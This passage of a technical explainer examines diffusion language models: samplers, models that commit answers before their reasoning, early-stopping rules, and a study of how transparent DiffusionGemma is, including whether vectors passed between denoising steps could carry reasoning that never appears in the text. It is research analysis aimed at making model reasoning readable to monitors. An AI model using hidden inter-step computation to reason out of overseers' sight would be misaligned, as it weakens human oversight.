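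The last two rows isolate the effect of adding the intermediate layers to the entropy budget. Accuracy stays about the same, while LLaDA needs 10% to 11% fewer passes and Dream needs 4% to 7% fewer. The stability test accounts for only a small share of commits (about 9% in one set of LLaDA runs) because most tokens qualify through confidence alone.

He and colleagues report speeds 2.4 to 6.1 times those of the default samplers, which commit one token per pass. Most of this gain is possible without a lens. In their measurements, Fast-dLLM, which commits every token with confidence above 0.9, is 2.4 to 5.6 times as fast as the default. Their full method is more accurate than Fast-dLLM in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, often by less than a point, but faster in only two. In the other six, the fastest method is a variant of theirs that uses blocks instead of the entropy budget.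 This variant is less accurate than Fast-dLLM in seven of the eight combinations.

The tokens that passed the stability test in those LLaDA runs had a median persistence of 7, so the median token settled at layer 26. LLaDA's tokens become readable at that same depth, so the logit lens is unlikely to show much longer runs of agreement. A tuned lens might, but its translators are trained to match the final output, so layers would agree more easily and the thresholds would need to be set again.

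### Answers that arrive before their working

Confidence can be high at the end of a response long before the reasoning is complete. LLaDA's first pass over an empty response gives a U-shaped confidence profile, highest near both ends. He et al. attribute the peak at the end to formatting habits. In one of their examples, a sampler without blocks committed early to a total of $1330, and the correct total of $1430 appeared when they delayed the answer.

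Accuracy was 57.0% when confidence alone determined the order in which tokens were filled in. Holding back the answer until every other token was in place raised it to 62.3%. Also requiring the operands of each calculation to be filled in before its result raised it to 72.0%. Almost two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the order within the working.

#### How often it happens

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, call a response answer-first if the answer's median commit step comes before that of the reasoning printed ahead of it. They compared an unrestricted sampler with one that could commit only within 16 positions of the left-most mask. These are their results for LLaDA-8B with 512 response positions:

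| Problems | Answer-first, unrestricted | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 15.9% | 76.9% | 82.5% |
| GSM8K, told to think step by step | 24.5% | 74.3% | 83.2% |
| MATH-500 | 73.9% | 27.5% | 35.6% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning made early answers more common, although the instruction is supposed to make a model reason first. On MATH-500, LLaDA typically committed the answer 23% of the way through generation and the middle of its reasoning at 50%. On the same benchmark, Dream wrote only about 2% of its reasoning after committing the answer.

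The gain on MATH-500 also depends on response length. For LLaDA-8B, it shrinks from 9.3 points with 256 positions to 0.4 with 1,024. In short responses, most of the reasoning comes after the answer and can no longer change it, so it takes up space that useful reasoning could have filled. Longer responses contain much less of this late reasoning.

The restriction corrected 59.5% of the answer-first errors on GSM8K and 16.4% of the other errors. These comparisons do not prove that early answers cause errors, because problems that tend to produce early answers may differ from the rest in other ways.

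#### Delaying only the answer

Yeom and colleagues ran a controlled test on 640 GSM8K problems rewritten as multiple-choice questions. Each response had 280 masked positions for reasoning and one for the answer (A, B, C or D). In one condition, the sampler could not fill the answer position before step 140. In the control condition, it could not fill a reasoning position that it would otherwise have filled at about the same time as the answer.

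| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped all three models more than delaying a reasoning token. Dream gained the most, partly because it had the most room to improve. Delaying a reasoning token controls for timing but not for the token's importance, so delaying some other influential token might help too.

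The reserved position also made the problem worse. Without a delay, LLaDA-8B filled the position after about 2% of the steps and Dream after less than 1%, compared with 23% and 42%, respectively, on MATH-500. The results therefore apply to formats with a fixed place for the answer. The benefit could be much smaller in ordinary responses, especially Dream's.

### Reading the answer early

An early prediction does no harm if the sampler leaves the position masked. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, looked at LLaDA's final-layer predictions during generation and recorded when the correct answer first ranked top. On GSM8K they found:

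| Sampler and prompt | Correct by 25% of steps | Correct by 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence remasking | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Low-confidence remasking, with "Answer:" in place | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random remasking | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The percentages include only problems that the model eventually got right. With "Answer:" in place, LLaDA solved 77.1% of the problems, so 75.8% of the solved problems is about 58% of the total. The 97.2% for random remasking comes from a setup without blocks, whereas low-confidence remasking used blocks of 32, so comparing the two samplers does not separate the effect of the commit rule from that of the block structure. Random remasking also solved fewer problems in a separate test, so its percentage may cover an easier set.

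Adding "Answer:" near the end of the response triples the share of correct answers at the halfway point, even though it gives the model no information about the solution. Part of the delay without the marker must therefore come from uncertainty about where the answer will go. A readout at one fixed position cannot detect an answer that is already likely but whose position is not yet settled. The marker also creates the kind of reserved position that led to premature answers in Yeom and colleagues' test, so the early predictions may partly result from the format.

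#### Whether an early answer is right

Someone watching a generation before it finishes needs to know how often an answer that looks settled halfway through turns out to be correct. The table above does not include that rate.

Li and colleagues found that on failed problems, the wrong answer usually changed for the last time in the final 20% of the steps, which is some evidence that a long-stable answer is more likely to be right. But they recorded the first match for correct answers and the last change for wrong ones. If a correct answer ranks top at step 60 of 256, disappears, and returns at step 240, it counts as early by the first measure and late by the second. *MDPO* reports that LLaDA sometimes reaches a correct answer and then changes it, so such reversals do happen. Recording the last change for both groups would make them comparable.

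Li and colleagues also used early answers in a stopping rule called Prophet. At each step, Prophet averages the gap between the two highest logits over the answer positions. It fills all remaining masks at once when this average is large enough. On GSM8K, the average gap has to reach 8 in the first third of the steps, 5 in the second and 3.5 in the last. The top token is about 3,000 times as probable as the runner-up at a gap of 8, and about 33 times as probable at a gap of 3.5.

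With this rule, LLaDA scored 77.9% on GSM8K in about 160 steps, compared with 77.1% in the full 256. Results on other tasks were mostly close to the full run, but LLaDA lost 3.3 points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. High confidence at the answer position is therefore a workable stopping signal on some tasks. After an early stop, however, the model fills in the rest of the working in a single step with the answer already in place, so the working is poor evidence of how the model reached the answer.

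### DiffusionGemma

In LLaDA and Dream, only committed tokens carry over to the next step. DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind, passes on much more. It starts from random tokens instead of masks and can change any token at any step. It also converts its predictions at each position into a vector and feeds that vector into the next pass:

$$S^t = \mathrm{softmax}(z^t / \tau_t)\, W_E$$

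Here zᵗ are the logits at step t, τₜ is a temperature that falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and W_E is the table of token embeddings. If the softmax gives "warm" 0.6, "cold" 0.3 and "fresh" 0.1, the vector is the average of the three embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. A small network transforms this vector and adds it to the embedding of the current token at that position. The next pass therefore receives information about "cold" as a serious alternative, even though the text contains only one word at that position.

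Such vectors could let a model reason across many steps without any of it appearing in the text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's study of its own model, measures this risk as opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between points that a person can read. At 48 steps, the upper bound for DiffusionGemma is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the autoregressive model it comes from, if the vectors are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so the 28.6 figure is a worst case.

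#### What the vectors contain

Engels and colleagues tested how much of each vector the model needs by keeping only the most probable tokens and spreading the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Scores on maths, science and coding tests stayed about the same when they kept the top eight tokens, or all tokens with a probability above 0.03, so the model needs little beyond its top few tokens on these tasks. In follow-up runs with more steps and a gentler sampler, keeping only the most probable token was enough for good performance.

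In responses to 800 real user prompts, more than 85% of the tokens above 0.03 were guesses at the text to come, even at the first steps. A token counted as a guess if it matched or was similar in meaning to the final token at its own position or at one up to ten places away.

This definition is generous because it allows 21 positions and the 50 nearest neighbours of each token, so around a thousand vocabulary entries can count as a match. Common words and punctuation would often match by chance. Comparing the guesses with the final text of an unrelated response would show how often this happens.

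The allowance for neighbouring positions reflects real model behaviour. When the model wrote a function that checks for balanced brackets, "bracket" first appeared as a likely token across a whole stretch of the description and later settled into specific places, so the model seemed to determine the word before its position. In another case, the predictions mixed two versions of the same sentence, one with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer that pushed every later word one place to the right. Because a readout treats each position separately, it doesn't show which tokens belong to the same version.

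Final-layer readouts can also predict the length of a response. DiffusionGemma fills unused positions with padding, so the expected length is the sum, over all positions, of the probability that the position is not padding. If the padding probabilities at five positions are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1, the expected length is 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0 = 3.1 tokens. Engels and colleagues tested this on one question about photosynthesis, varying the number of sentences requested, and found that the sum after a single denoising step was close to the actual length.

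#### Predictions that never reach the text

Some intermediate predictions matter even though they don't appear in the finished text. When DiffusionGemma had to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before giving its reasoning, it first favoured 9, which would be right if 400 itself counted. It changed this to 8 as it developed its reasoning. In another task, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It often wrote the 3 first, worked out the next terms and only then replaced the 3 with "Gold".

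Tokens that never rank first can also affect predictions at other positions. Researchers following up this work asked the model to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It normally answered "G, J". At an intermediate step, they raised the probability of H at the first position while keeping G on top. One step later, the second letter changed from J to K, which is three places after H. On average, raising other letters also favoured the letters three places after them. Raising several letters at once favoured all the matching letters more often than chance.

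The intervention shows that DiffusionGemma can compute with a second choice, but the researchers added that choice themselves. They also found no significant effect in tasks that required multiplication or absolute values. In one case, a second choice arose without added probability. While writing a word-level palindrome, the model first favoured a phrase about falling leaves and then switched to "All for one and one for all". Removing the second phrase's probability while it was still the weaker candidate could prevent the switch. Top-token readouts from the early steps would have shown only the phrase about leaves.

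### Computation inside a single pass

Final-layer readouts show what each pass produces, but not how the layers produced it. For example, in a problem from Li and colleagues, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, and the model must give the total. Halfway through generation, the answer already reads 3, while "2 / 2 = 1" is still masked.

The final-layer readouts at those masks might already show "1", since one pass can predict several related tokens. He and colleagues give an example of a single pass filling in both a sum and its result. But even a "1" would not prove that the answer depended on it, because the positions can influence each other only through hidden states in earlier layers. If the readouts show nothing relevant, the halving may have happened only in hidden states, or the model may have recognised a familiar type of problem without halving anything.

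The order in which the model commits tokens is even less informative. Yeom and colleagues caution that it does not show when the network finished a calculation, because an answer committed after a few steps has already gone through several full passes. Finding the calculation requires readouts from intermediate layers and the swap tests for hidden states. Engels and colleagues tried the logit lens on DiffusionGemma's intermediate layers, but it did not work well, and they suggest trying the tuned lens next. Their evidence that the vectors between steps are readable therefore doesn't extend to the layers inside a step.

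### What applies to LLaDA and Dream

With standard samplers and no cache, LLaDA and Dream start every pass from readable tokens alone, so their longest unreadable chain of computation is a single pass, however many steps the generation takes. DiffusionGemma's favourable case is similar, but it depends on an assumption about vectors that plain masked models don't need.

The same limit prevents LLaDA from doing some of what DiffusionGemma does. Raising the probability of H at a masked position would affect the next step only if it changed which tokens the sampler commits. The "Gold" strategy would also fail, because later steps could use the 3 only if the sampler committed it, and a standard sampler could not replace it afterwards. Within one pass, the hidden state at a masked position can still represent a 3 and influence other positions.

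The length forecast should be easy to try on LLaDA, which learned to end short answers with end-of-text tokens. Samplers that suppress those tokens would distort the forecast, so it should use the unmodified logits. Counting matches at nearby positions could also help at early steps, when requiring a match at the exact position may miss a word that the model has not yet placed. This count would need the token-frequency baseline computed over the same window, since a wider window produces more accidental matches.

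#### Soft masks

Some masked models do pass predictions between steps. Hersche, Moor-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models*, replace the fixed mask vector with a mixture:

$$\text{input} = (1-\lambda)\,m + \lambda \sum_{v \in \text{top } k} \pi_v\, e_v$$

Here m is the mask embedding, e_v is the embedding of token v, and π_v is the token's probability in the previous step, rescaled so that the top k add up to 1. The weight λ is larger when the previous prediction had low entropy. Suppose the top two tokens were "warm" at 0.6 and "cold" at 0.3, and λ is 0.3. The new input is then 70% mask, 20% "warm" and 10% "cold".

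Hersche and colleagues trained this mechanism into a small masked model and into Dream-7B. It improved Dream's results on coding tests, especially with few denoising steps, which suggests that the predictions a standard sampler discards contain useful information. Zhong and colleagues' variant of LLaDA, which passes on whole hidden states, suggests the same for the base model, though hidden states are harder to inspect than a mixture of a few named tokens.

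With soft masks, the input at a masked position includes a mixture of the previous step's top tokens. If "warm" ranks top there in two consecutive steps, the second readout may partly copy the first, so the copying baseline applies to masked positions as well. It should compare the readout with the previous step's top tokens, both before and after replacing "warm" in the mixture with another word.

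After the first step, masked positions no longer share one input vector, so different readouts at row 0 no longer indicate an error. To replay a generation, the program has to save the mixture at every masked position along with the tokens, because the same visible text can now produce different hidden states.
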